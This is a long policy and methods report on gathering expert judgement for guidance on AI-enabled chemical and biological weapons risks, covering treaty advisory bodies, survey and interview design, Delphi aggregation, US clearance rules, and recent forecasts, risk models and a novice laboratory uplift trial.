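Treaty bodies can give national officials a shared vocabulary. The OPCW report includes a glossary of technical terms, and the Trieste participants proposed a primer on AI for member states, with definitions and examples of what the tools can and cannot do. Shared definitions would prevent some confusion over words like "biosecurity". Under the Biological Weapons Convention, it usually means keeping dangerous organisms and toxins secure and under oversight, but people in public health or agriculture may use it differently. A developer who follows guidance from several countries needs to know which meaning each one uses.

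They can also supply an agreed technical starting point. An American official who writes that AI makes it easier to plan a chemical synthesis could cite a group with members from 14 countries, which a foreign company or government would find harder to dismiss than an American assessment. This is especially useful for chemistry, because NIST's open call and the EU's scientific panel brought in so little chemistry expertise.

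The most important advantage of scientific advice under the treaties may be its reach. Few countries can afford an institute like Britain's, but an AI tool for planning chemical syntheses can be built and run anywhere. The International Science Council (2025), a federation of scientific organisations, argued that all member states of the biological treaty should get timely advice whatever their own scientific resources. A customs officer in a country with no AI specialists could use a good list of warning signs from the OPCW, and might see a suspicious shipment that no AI company would hear about.

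Guidance writers can't rely on treaty bodies for quick advice. The OPCW group's report came out 20 months after the Director-General's announcement and several months after the group finished hearing evidence. The group concluded that no single assessment would be enough and asked for continued monitoring. Short updates between full reports would help, and the OPCW could start with automated laboratories, where the group expects barriers to keep falling.

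The treaties' scientific advisory bodies will also see little secret information. An AI company is unlikely to show unpublished results from testing its models for weapons risks to a committee with members from a dozen or more countries, some of them rivals, and intelligence agencies have even more reason to refuse. National institutes are better placed to review such material. They could still pass on general findings to the treaty bodies, for example that a certain type of safeguard keeps failing, without revealing how they know.

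The advice is also not binding. The OPCW's working group acknowledged that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought it could contribute to standards for certifying AI tools used in chemistry. There has been little time to incorporate the group's work into national or EU guidance. NIST released its second draft in the month the group's mandate began, and the European Commission published its code of practice eight months before the group reported. The consortium building chemical and biological tests for the EU's AI Office could be among the first to use the group's findings on synthesis planning and automated laboratories.

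## How to combine a survey of experts with interviews

The advisory bodies described so far worked mostly by discussion and seldom counted how many specialists held a given view. Researchers can use a survey to get that count and interviews to learn the reasons behind each view. When they plan from the start to combine the two, they call it a mixed-methods study. The technique comes mainly from health and education research, but it also suits a team writing guidance on AI and weapons, because the team needs to know how many specialists support a safeguard and what might make it fail.

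This section uses an invented example throughout. A guidance team is considering whether to recommend a new test for AI models, an uplift study in which novices would attempt a harmless biology experiment before a developer releases a model. The team asks 400 chemists, biologists and AI researchers whether the guidance should recommend the test. It receives 120 answers, of which 72 (60%) are yes.

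### Which comes first

*Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs* (Fetters, Curry and Creswell, 2013) describes three basic designs. In an exploratory sequential design, researchers do the interviews first and use them to write the questionnaire. One team did this when adapting an American patient survey for the Arabian Gulf. Its interviewees raised gender relations, diet and interpreters, none of which the original survey covered, and the team used their phrases in the new questions. This order suits officials who don't yet know what to ask, as NIST's staff perhaps didn't in 2024. In the invented study, before the team put its question to 400 people, one conversation with a chemist might have revealed that a biology experiment is a poor guide to chemical risks.

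In an explanatory sequential design, a team runs the survey first and then uses interviews to explain the results. This design suits a team that already has a clear proposal and wants to know why experts disagree about it. The team can also use the survey answers to decide whom to interview.

In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of evidence over the same period and then compare them. Fetters and colleagues use the example of a study on adaptive clinical trials, which change their design as results come in. The 53 participants, who included doctors, statisticians, officials and patient advocates, rated the ethical advantages and disadvantages on scales from 0 to 100 and explained their reasons in comments and small groups. The comments gave the range of arguments, and the scales showed that two of the four groups were polarised. This is probably the quickest design, but interviewers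 can't ask about surprising survey results because the survey hasn't been analysed yet.

Larger projects combine these designs. In a study of heart-attack care, researchers chose 11 hospitals with death rates in the best or worst 5% and interviewed 158 staff. They used the interviews to write a 68-question survey, which 537 hospitals (91% of those asked) answered. Hospitals that encouraged clinicians to solve problems creatively had death rates 0.84 percentage points lower. The project took four years, which is too long for guidance on AI. A guidance team could do a smaller version, with a handful of interviews to decide what to ask, a short survey, and then interviews with the people whose answers most need explaining.

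### Deciding who counts as an expert

The team should write down its definition of an expert before it sees any names, or it may choose people whose views it already knows. The definition might require recent publications in a relevant field, several years of laboratory work, or experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Publications are the easiest to check, but a list drawn only from journals will miss many scientists in companies and government laboratories, who publish little and may know the most about why a process fails at a larger scale.

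Expertise is narrow, and a virologist is close to a layperson on chemical synthesis. The team can use the questionnaire to find out which topics people know from their own work, and report their answers on those topics separately.

Researchers often choose interviewees for their knowledge or position, which is called purposive sampling. They may also use snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. Snowball sampling is good at finding people with practical skills and no public profile, but scientists tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Researchers can reduce this bias by starting with several people who don't know each other and limiting how many names each interviewee can suggest. With either method, percentages describe only the people who took part.

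### How much 60% support is worth

If the 120 respondents were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 120), or about 9 percentage points. Because the sample covers a large share of a group of 400, the team can also apply the finite-population correction. This multiplies the margin by √((400 − 120) ÷ (400 − 1)), or 0.84, and reduces it to about 7 points.

The team asked all 400 people on the list. The 120 who answered chose to, so they aren't a random sample. Support across the whole list could be anywhere from 18% (72 of 400), if the other 280 all oppose the test, to 88% (352 of 400), if they all favour it. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

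Both extremes are unlikely. The test has majority support on the list if at least 129 of the 280 non-respondents (about 46%) favour it, and the team can try to find out whether that many do.

The overall figure also hides differences between fields.

| Field | Listed | Answered | In favour | Margin of error if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 100 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 18 points |
| Biologists | 150 | 50 | 27 (54%) | 14 points |
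| AI researchers | 150 | 40 | 30 (75%) | 13 points |

Much of the support comes from AI researchers, few of whom have run a laboratory experiment. Only 30 chemists answered, so the margin of error is about 18 points and the team can't tell whether most chemists support the test, even on the generous assumption that the 30 are typical. Weighting each field by its share of the list moves total support only from 60% to 61%, and it can't correct for a difference between the chemists who answered and the 70 who didn't.

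### Interviewing people who said no, or nothing

To learn what the 280 non-respondents think, the team phones 40 of them, chosen at random, and asks only the main question. Thirty answer, and 12 of them (40%) favour the test. If that rate holds for all 280, another 112 people are in favour. Adding the original 72 gives 184 out of 400, or 46%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The apparent clear majority is now closer to an even split. Some doubt remains because ten of the 40 still haven't answered, but much less than before.

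The calls also reveal why people didn't reply. Some never saw the email, which does little harm to the results. Others may work for companies whose lawyers discourage written answers, or may consider the subject too sensitive for a web form. If most of the chemists who didn't reply had reasons like these, the survey has missed the chemists with the most recent practical experience, and more reminders won't persuade them to answer.

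The team should hold longer interviews with some of the 48 people who said no, choosing them deliberately rather than at random to hear the full range of objections. Suppose it interviews 12 from different fields and employers. Five object that a biology experiment is uninformative about chemistry, four that the results would arrive after the developer had released the model, and three that a harmless task would be too easy. Each objection calls for a different change. The team shouldn't rank the objections by how many people raised them, because a single dissenter can be right about a flaw that 72 supporters overlooked. It should also interview a few supporters, since some may have said yes on conditions they couldn't state in the questionnaire.

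To analyse the transcripts, researchers mark passages with short labels, called codes, such as "too slow" or "wrong task". They define each code in a codebook and later group related codes into themes. In the clinical-trials study, the researchers based their codes on the survey questions, which made the survey and interview results easy to match. They also added codes for ideas they had not expected.

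Two people should code some of the same transcripts separately. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, both apply the code "too slow" to 20, both leave it off 70, and each applies it alone to five. They agree on 90% of the passages, but because each used the code 25 times, chance alone would produce agreement on about 62.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which here is (90 − 62.5) ÷ (100 − 62.5), or 0.73. That is respectable, though the coders should still discuss the ten passages they disagreed on, since they may have found an ambiguity in the codebook.

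Researchers often stop interviewing when new conversations yield no new codes. In a snowball sample, this can happen just because the interviewees all know each other.

### Putting the two sets of results together

Fetters and colleagues name four ways to link the two kinds of evidence. Researchers can use the survey to select interviewees (connecting), use interviews to write the survey (building), compare the finished results of both (merging), or link the two repeatedly during a project, often a trial (embedding). The invented study uses connecting to find its dissenters and merging at the end.

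A joint display, usually a table, helps researchers merge survey and interview results. According to *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods*, a guide for nursing researchers, the right-hand column contains meta-inferences, which are conclusions drawn from both kinds of evidence.

| Survey result | Interviews | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Half the chemists who answered support the test | Dissenters think a biology task is uninformative about chemistry | Recommend the test for biological risks only, and develop another for chemistry |
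| 75% of AI researchers support it | Supporters expected results in weeks, and laboratory scientists expected months | Ask again with a realistic timetable |
| 60% of respondents support it, but only 40% of the non-respondents reached by phone | Some company scientists could not answer in writing | Do not claim majority support |

The interviews may confirm the survey, add to it or conflict with it. When the results conflict, Fetters and colleagues suggest collecting more data, re-analysing the existing data, looking to theory for an explanation, or questioning whether the survey measured what the researchers intended. The last option fits the second row of the table, where the AI researchers supported a quick test but the laboratory scientists doubted that one is possible.

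*Beyond integration*, a 2026 framework for mixed-methods research, proposes checking what researchers can infer from the combined evidence that they could not have inferred from either part alone. A report that presents survey percentages in one chapter and interview quotations in the next would probably fail this check. Even experienced fields struggle to integrate methods. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors*, a review of published studies, found that some authors gave no reason for combining methods and that the depth of integration varied.

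### Avoiding dangerous answers and protecting the people who give them

A survey of weapons-relevant expertise can itself create an information hazard. If 120 specialists each describe the step where a novice would get stuck and how to get past it, the combined answers could be more dangerous than any single answer. The team can avoid most of this risk by asking for judgements instead of methods. For example, it can ask "How often would a novice need expert help at this stage?", with a choice of five answers, instead of "How would a novice solve this problem?" Multiple-choice answers are also easier to analyse.

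The survey's open text boxes carry the most risk of collecting sensitive details, because the team can't control what people type. Each box should include a clear request not to name specific agents, suppliers or techniques. Interviewers need a similar script and permission to stop the recording. A specialist who has something important but sensitive to report needs another route, such as a meeting with cleared government scientists. The team will learn less from its own interviews this way, but that is acceptable if its main question is whether to recommend a test. Someone with laboratory experience should read the complete draft before publication.

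An anonymous survey collects no names, while in a confidential one the team knows who answered but doesn't publish their names. The invented study has to be confidential so that the team can follow up with dissenters and non-respondents. Protecting identities is harder in a small field, where removing names from quotations may not be enough. "A toxicologist at a national laboratory" could describe only three or four people, who all know each other. It helps to attribute quotations to broad fields and withhold results for very small groups. The team should also store the list of names separately from the answers.

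### Delphi panels and estimates of probability

Guidance teams sometimes need experts to estimate a probability rather than vote. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects such estimates without a meeting. Organisers ask each panellist separately for an estimate and their reasons. They then circulate a summary without names, and the panellists can revise their answers. This usually continues for two or three rounds, or until the answers stop changing.

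Because answers in a Delphi survey are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and panellists can change their answers without embarrassment. But people may move towards the middle simply because it is the middle, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy. Organisers should publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones. They also choose which of the panellists' reasons to circulate, and on this subject they would have to remove hazardous details, sometimes including the one that made an argument convincing.

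Suppose the guidance team asks a panel of five experts to estimate the chance that, within five years, someone without scientific training will use an AI model to make a chemical or biological weapon that kills more than 100 people. Suppose their answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The team can combine them in at least three ways.

The mean is the sum divided by five, or 5.3%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. For the geometric mean of odds, the team converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result, about 0.0146, corresponds to a probability of about 1.4%. If the team had decided to recommend a costly safeguard for any risk above 2%, it would recommend one if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other two averages.

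| Method | Original answers | If the highest answer were 40% | If the lowest answer were 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The mean is defensible when any of the five might be right, the team can't tell which, and it wants to estimate expected harm. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is 5.3%. But one expert's estimate of 20% accounts for three-quarters of that figure. The team should ask that expert for reasons before relying on the result, since the estimate might rest on unpublished evidence or a misreading of the question.

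The median describes typical opinion well, and typing errors barely affect it. But it is a poor basis for planning against disasters because it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. Here, the median would still be 1% if the two highest answers were both 90%.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense when the experts have much the same information and differ mainly in how they turn it into a number. It measures disagreement in ratios, which suits small probabilities, where the gap between 0.1% and 1% can matter as much as the gap between 1% and 10%. Also, if everyone learns the same new fact and updates correctly, the pooled figure is the same whether the team combines the answers before or after the update. However, the method is sensitive to very low answers. A single zero pulls the result to zero and, as the last column shows, a very low guess can more than halve it, even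 though few people can reliably tell 0.1% from 0.001%.

The team should choose its method before it sees the experts' answers. With only five experts, it should also publish all five estimates, because a reader learns more from the range of 0.1% to 20% than from any average.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

If an American agency such as NIST ran the hypothetical survey, it would normally need clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first. The Paperwork Reduction Act sets this requirement for agencies that put identical questions to ten or more people within 12 months. According to ACUS's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, the law covers questions about opinions as well as facts, even when answering is voluntary.

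*Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules and remained in force in August 2026. Current federal employees answering as part of their jobs don't count towards the ten, but retired ones do. The rules still apply if a contractor runs the survey, because the agency is still its sponsor. A university using a federal grant can survey whom it likes unless the agency specifically asked for the survey or the grant's terms require approval.

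The count also includes independent organisations to which recipients can reasonably be expected to forward the questions, so a snowball sample that starts with six recipients could pass the limit. Under the rule, questions addressed to all or most of an industry are presumed to have at least ten respondents, so an agency that sent a questionnaire to every leading AI developer might need clearance even if there were only seven.

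Interviews can count too, because the regulation covers interview guides and oral communications. 18F, a federal software team, advised its researchers that unstructured interviews were exempt if the follow-up questions changed with the conversation. But rewording a question may not be enough. *Frequently Asked Questions About PRA / Information Collection*, an archived 2012 page from IMLS, the federal museum and library agency, says that questions are identical if they seek the same level of information on the same subject. The safest course is to invite no more than nine people to be interviewed, since *Do I need clearance?*, a government guide, warns that seeking nine answers may still require clearance if more people are able to respond.

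### Nine months for a questionnaire

Most agencies estimate that clearance takes six to nine months, according to *PRA approval process*, another part of the government's guide. The agency publishes its plan, takes comments for 60 days and revises the plan, then sends it to OMB and opens another 30 days of comment. OMB typically decides within 60 days. Surveys that use statistical methods require additional paperwork. Approval lasts up to three years, but the agency needs new approval for any substantive change. A questionnaire that names particular AI models would probably be out of date before it was approved, so the questions should be about what models can do.

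Under the Code of Federal Regulations, OMB will not normally approve a statistical survey unless its design can produce results that apply to the whole group under study. The invented survey, with a response rate of 30%, would be easier to defend if the application included the follow-up calls to non-respondents. OMB also will not normally approve a promise of confidentiality that has no basis in a statute or regulation. An agency therefore has to check what it can legally promise before telling a company chemist that nobody will see her answers.

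Several exceptions are useful to a guidance team:

- Open calls such as NIST's are exempt only if the agency doesn't make commenters give details about themselves, beyond identification, as a condition of fully considering their views. It therefore can't insist on knowing their fields or funding.
- Officials can collect opinions at a public meeting, where nobody should discuss hazardous details.
- Once OMB has approved a survey, the agency can ask respondents non-standard questions to clarify their answers. This would seem to cover the interviews with dissenters. Non-respondents have given no answers to clarify, so the application should include them from the start.
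- In an emergency, OMB can approve a survey for up to 90 days. The agency must show that it needs the information quickly and can't follow the normal procedure, for example because public harm is likely or something unforeseen has happened. The sudden appearance of a dangerous ability in a released model might qualify, but a routine update of guidance probably would not.

OMB also offers a fast track, in which it raises any objections within five business days. This fits poorly here because *Paperwork Reduction Act Fast Track Process* recommends it for work on improving services, where the agency doesn't need statistical rigour or intend to publish the results. The fast track might suit a quick check of whether developers find a draft easy to use.

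While a team waits for comments on its first notice, it could interview up to nine specialists and use their answers to improve the questionnaire before it goes to OMB. The clarifying interviews would follow the survey. Even with this overlap, the whole project would take most of a year. An agency that skips clearance risks a legal challenge to decisions based on the data, according to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, and OMB reports violations to Congress and the president.

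A Delphi panel of nine or fewer people stays under the limit. With a larger panel, the agency would have to describe the later rounds in its application before it knew the results of the early ones. If it wanted the panel to agree on joint advice, it would also need to consider the rules on federal advisory committees.

These rules don't apply to Britain's institute, the European Commission or a think tank spending its own money. An American agency that is short of time may do better to read an independent group's survey than to run its own, though it then can't influence the questions.

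### Ethics review

Federal rules on research with human subjects may also apply. An institutional review board, a committee that protects participants, checks that people can refuse and that the researchers will keep sensitive answers safe. Surveys and interviews with adults are often exempt from full review, particularly if nobody could identify the respondents or if disclosure wouldn't damage their careers, finances or reputations. Asking a chemist only about chemistry, not about herself, may not count as research on a human subject. The researchers in the invented study should still ask a board to decide, because an industry scientist who criticises her employer's safety test could lose her job.

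A board's approval doesn't mean the study is safe to publish. Under the federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge when they assess risk. A study could therefore treat its participants well and still publish ways around a safeguard, so the team needs a separate reviewer for information hazards.

### Eight experts and an honest label

GAO's January 2026 report on risky pathogen research is a good model of how to state the limits of a small set of interviews. GAO could have surveyed hundreds of scientists, because the Paperwork Reduction Act regulation doesn't apply to it. It interviewed eight to supplement its review of published work, and called them a "nongeneralizable" selection, meaning that their views can't be taken to represent those of experts as a whole.

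An appendix explains how GAO chose the experts it interviewed. Staff identified 31 candidates from earlier GAO work, the membership of the government's biosecurity board and published articles. They interviewed four who had written articles found in the literature search. They judged that 24 of the other 27 had relevant experience, and that eight of those 24 had publicly emphasised the risks of the research and seven its benefits. They then chose two from each group, looking for people with both practical and government experience.

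The interviews used open-ended questions, and GAO reported how many of the eight experts gave each answer. Seven thought the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. They split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses.

GAO split half of its selection evenly between the two camps, and in doing so passed over nine experienced people who had not publicly emphasised either side. This method is good at bringing out the best arguments from both sides, but it may make opinion look more divided than it is. A journalist who wrote that half of all experts doubt the benefits would be wrong, as the information in the appendix shows.

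A guidance team could easily imitate GAO's appendix. In the hypothetical study, the team would write "72 of the 120 people who answered, out of 400 invited" wherever it gave the 60% figure, and report the follow-up calls in the next sentence. It would describe the 12 dissenters' objections without turning them into percentages.

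## What surveys, forecasts and workshops of experts have found

Since 2025, researchers have asked biologists and biosecurity specialists to estimate how much danger AI adds. Two sets of predictions have already been tested. AI models matched virologists on a written test years earlier than one group of experts expected, and they helped novices in the laboratory far less than another group expected.

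### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The prediction about the written test comes from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2025 survey. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

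The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Workshops and think tanks are good places to find informed people, but many of those people chose the field because they already took the danger seriously.

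Participants estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability. For some of these scenarios, they also assumed that governments and companies had adopted safeguards.

| What the experts assumed | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
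|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on both AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards removed about 90% of the risk that the influenza scenario had added, but they were demanding. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its restrictions), and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers check customers and orders. None of this is fully in place, so the 0.4% applies to a much better protected world than the present one.

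In the table, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk if a model enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza than if a model did well on a test, even though the first result would be far more alarming. The gap is small and could be noise, but the inconsistency is a reason to read these answers as "several times higher than now" and to ignore the decimal places.

### The test that models passed early

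The troubleshooting test was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared them and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The institute thought models had probably also reached another of its thresholds, which was for long written questions about biological threats.

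When models first matched experts depends on the test. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the 42% achieved by the median scientist with a doctorate. Only months later, UK AISI reported that the best models were well ahead of specialists on a similar task.

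If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a new group after o3's result, the median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The participants were different, and some may not have known about o3. People may also overreact when a survey asks them to imagine a single dramatic advance, or a high test score may have seemed less frightening after a model achieved it and no disaster followed. A guidance writer who planned to act when a model passed this test would have acted in April 2025, based on a forecast that a later panel did not share.

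### A risk estimate built from a survey and interviews

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) combined a survey with interviews. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to use test results to estimate one narrow risk, that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

He used the institute's survey, case studies of past attacks and interviews with specialists in virology, biosafety and national security. His model multiplies six estimates, including how many people have the means to attack, how many of them would try, and how likely a release would be to spread. Many interviewees told him that no single technical obstacle blocks all attacks and that safety comes from several imperfect layers of protection, so he structured the model to examine what would happen if AI weakened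 more than one layer at once.

In March and April 2025, Righetti then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to check his work. He paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each for about five hours of work. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave a low and a high estimate for each part of the model, saw the result those estimates implied and could overrule it. Afterwards they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own.

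| | Chance per year now | If AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Righetti acknowledges this anchoring and presents it as a trade-off for giving people detailed information. Answers varied so much that some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

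The experts' answers are also only loosely consistent. In the AI scenario, their median probability of an epidemic tripled, while their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. If each epidemic killed as many people as before, expected deaths should have tripled too. Medians of separate questions need not be consistent, so officials should be careful about combining them.

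### The trial with 153 novices

The trigger in Righetti's scenario is a randomised trial in which AI enables ten more in every hundred science graduates to recover an influenza virus within three months. He was also a senior author on the closest thing to such a trial, though it used a harmless virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had internet access, and 77, chosen at random, also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing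 human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate for people with only the internet is 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly be anything from about 1.6% to 17%. The top of that range is ten percentage points above 6.6%, so the trial cannot firmly rule out even a gain as large as Righetti's trigger.

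The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Some of the other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the people with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

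The trial left out several tasks a real attacker would face, such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and joining the steps into one process. It also left out models released after the trial and users who are better at getting help from models. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum and the funder Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A finding of no significant benefit from using a model suits the Forum's members. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used a model.

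### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how much large language models would improve wet lab skills, before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with the actual results.

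| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, which counts against the view that laboratory experience is the main qualification for this work. Their error was mostly about beginners, as they had apparently forgotten how hard laboratory work is for someone who has never done it. They expected models to raise the success rate by a third, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4 times, while the superforecasters expected it to double. This comparison uses group medians, and with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

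Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reported that superforecasters in an earlier tournament also generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, except for natural pathogens. Skill at predicting an eight-week trial may not carry over to epidemics, so the lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. This gap is small relative to the spread of answers in the full sample, where a quarter answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more.

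Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers were closer together. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but participants had also seen each other's forecasts and may have just moved towards the middle, as can happen in a Delphi survey.

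The forecasters also estimated how the results of future trials would affect their forecasts. If 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median outbreak forecast would be 0.7%. They expected that if the trial were actually repeated, 7% of the people with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those gains are slow, and experts have already been badly wrong once about the speed of progress.

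### Workshops

Organisers of workshops usually ask experts what to do about a risk rather than how large it is. In January 2026, RAND and another organisation, Helena, brought 22 people to Washington for two days. They included AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and "systems thinkers" (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*). Small teams each took one part of the problem, such as model capabilities, supply chains or gaps in governance, and designed safeguards for it. They also had to identify how each safeguard might fail, what it depended on and who would carry it out.

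The workshop's ideas for safeguards offer practical help that a probability estimate can't, and RAND published them within about four months. But the workshop was set up to produce safeguards, so the number of ideas isn't evidence that the danger is large. It also involved only 22 invited people working in small teams, so it can't show how widely specialists support any of the ideas.

RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop with about 25 experts in Paris in February 2025. According to the workshop report, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), participants answered questionnaires beforehand and then met for three discussion sessions. The report favours measurable "if-then" thresholds even where nobody can put a number on the whole risk. The National Academies committee recommended much the same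 approach the following month.

The Center for Global Security Research's *Biosecurity 2026* (2026) reports that participants at another workshop, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in March 2026, could not find a good explanation for why biological attacks are so rare. The reason matters for every forecast in this section. If attacks are rare because the science is hard, AI could remove the main protection, but if hardly anyone wants to commit one, better laboratory advice would change much less.

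### No figures for chemistry

All the probabilities above are for biological threats. There seems to be no published survey of specialists on how likely AI is to lead to a chemical attack, although an unpublished one may exist. The nearest is probably a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, conducted long before AI chatbots. Righetti cites its estimate of a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years.

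According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence is scarce in both fields partly because much of the relevant data is classified and researchers who study AI's help with weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the weapons treaties. For chemistry, the report suggests making a pharmaceutical as a harmless stand-in for a weapon. These obstacles apply much less to a survey that asks only for probabilities. The institute's questionnaire could be adapted for toxic chemicals fairly cheaply, with casualty numbers suited to a threat that doesn't spread from person to person.

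### How much weight the numbers can bear

People who favour structured forecasts point out that there is very little other evidence. Steph Batalis, who responded to NIST's open call on Georgetown's behalf, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, compared with a huge number of cyberattacks. Any official who recommends a safeguard, or decides against one, has made some guess about the risk. A survey at least records such guesses, so other people can see where they differ and debate them.

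Peppin, Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025). They argue that a confident answer needs a sound account of how AI could lead to harm and a robust way to test that account, and they found existing research immature and often speculative. They first released the paper in December 2024, before any of the results described here, so they were criticising the field rather than these particular studies. Taken further, their argument implies that guidance should wait for experiments that cover the whole chain from idea to harm, because a survey may only measure what a small community already assumes.

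The community is small. Righetti drew on the institute's survey, found his five superforecasters through it and then helped to lead the trial. Bridget Williams of the institute worked on both of its surveys and helped with his. Jassi Pannu, who sits on the EU's scientific panel, reviewed his report. But his six experts included Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, a book on biological threats. The experts also gave ranges that did not overlap, which they would not have done if they had merely shared one assumption.

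Waiting will not make the complete experiment possible, because it would require releasing a dangerous pathogen. Researchers will always have to test harmless stand-ins for parts of the chain, and someone will have to judge what the results mean for the rest. Laboratory trials also cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

Sceptics still have a strong argument that researchers could test many more links than they have, including whether novices can set up a laboratory or carry out the steps as one process. They can also point to a single trial with 153 people, which showed that most of the 77 forecasters had got a prediction wrong. Forecasters can make such trials more useful by stating beforehand what each result would mean, as the institute's participants did.

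Whether the evidence is good enough depends on the decision. If accurate, a 0.3% annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year. That seems enough to justify cheap measures such as screening DNA orders, even if the true risk is several times lower. A rule against releasing model weights would hinder science much more, and the case for it could depend on whether the risk is nearer 0.005% or 1%, which the surveys can't establish.

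These studies may also focus on the wrong people. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed by Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist, for example, already has the laboratory skills that the trial's participants lacked, and could recognise bad advice from a model. None of these studies measured how much AI would help such a person.

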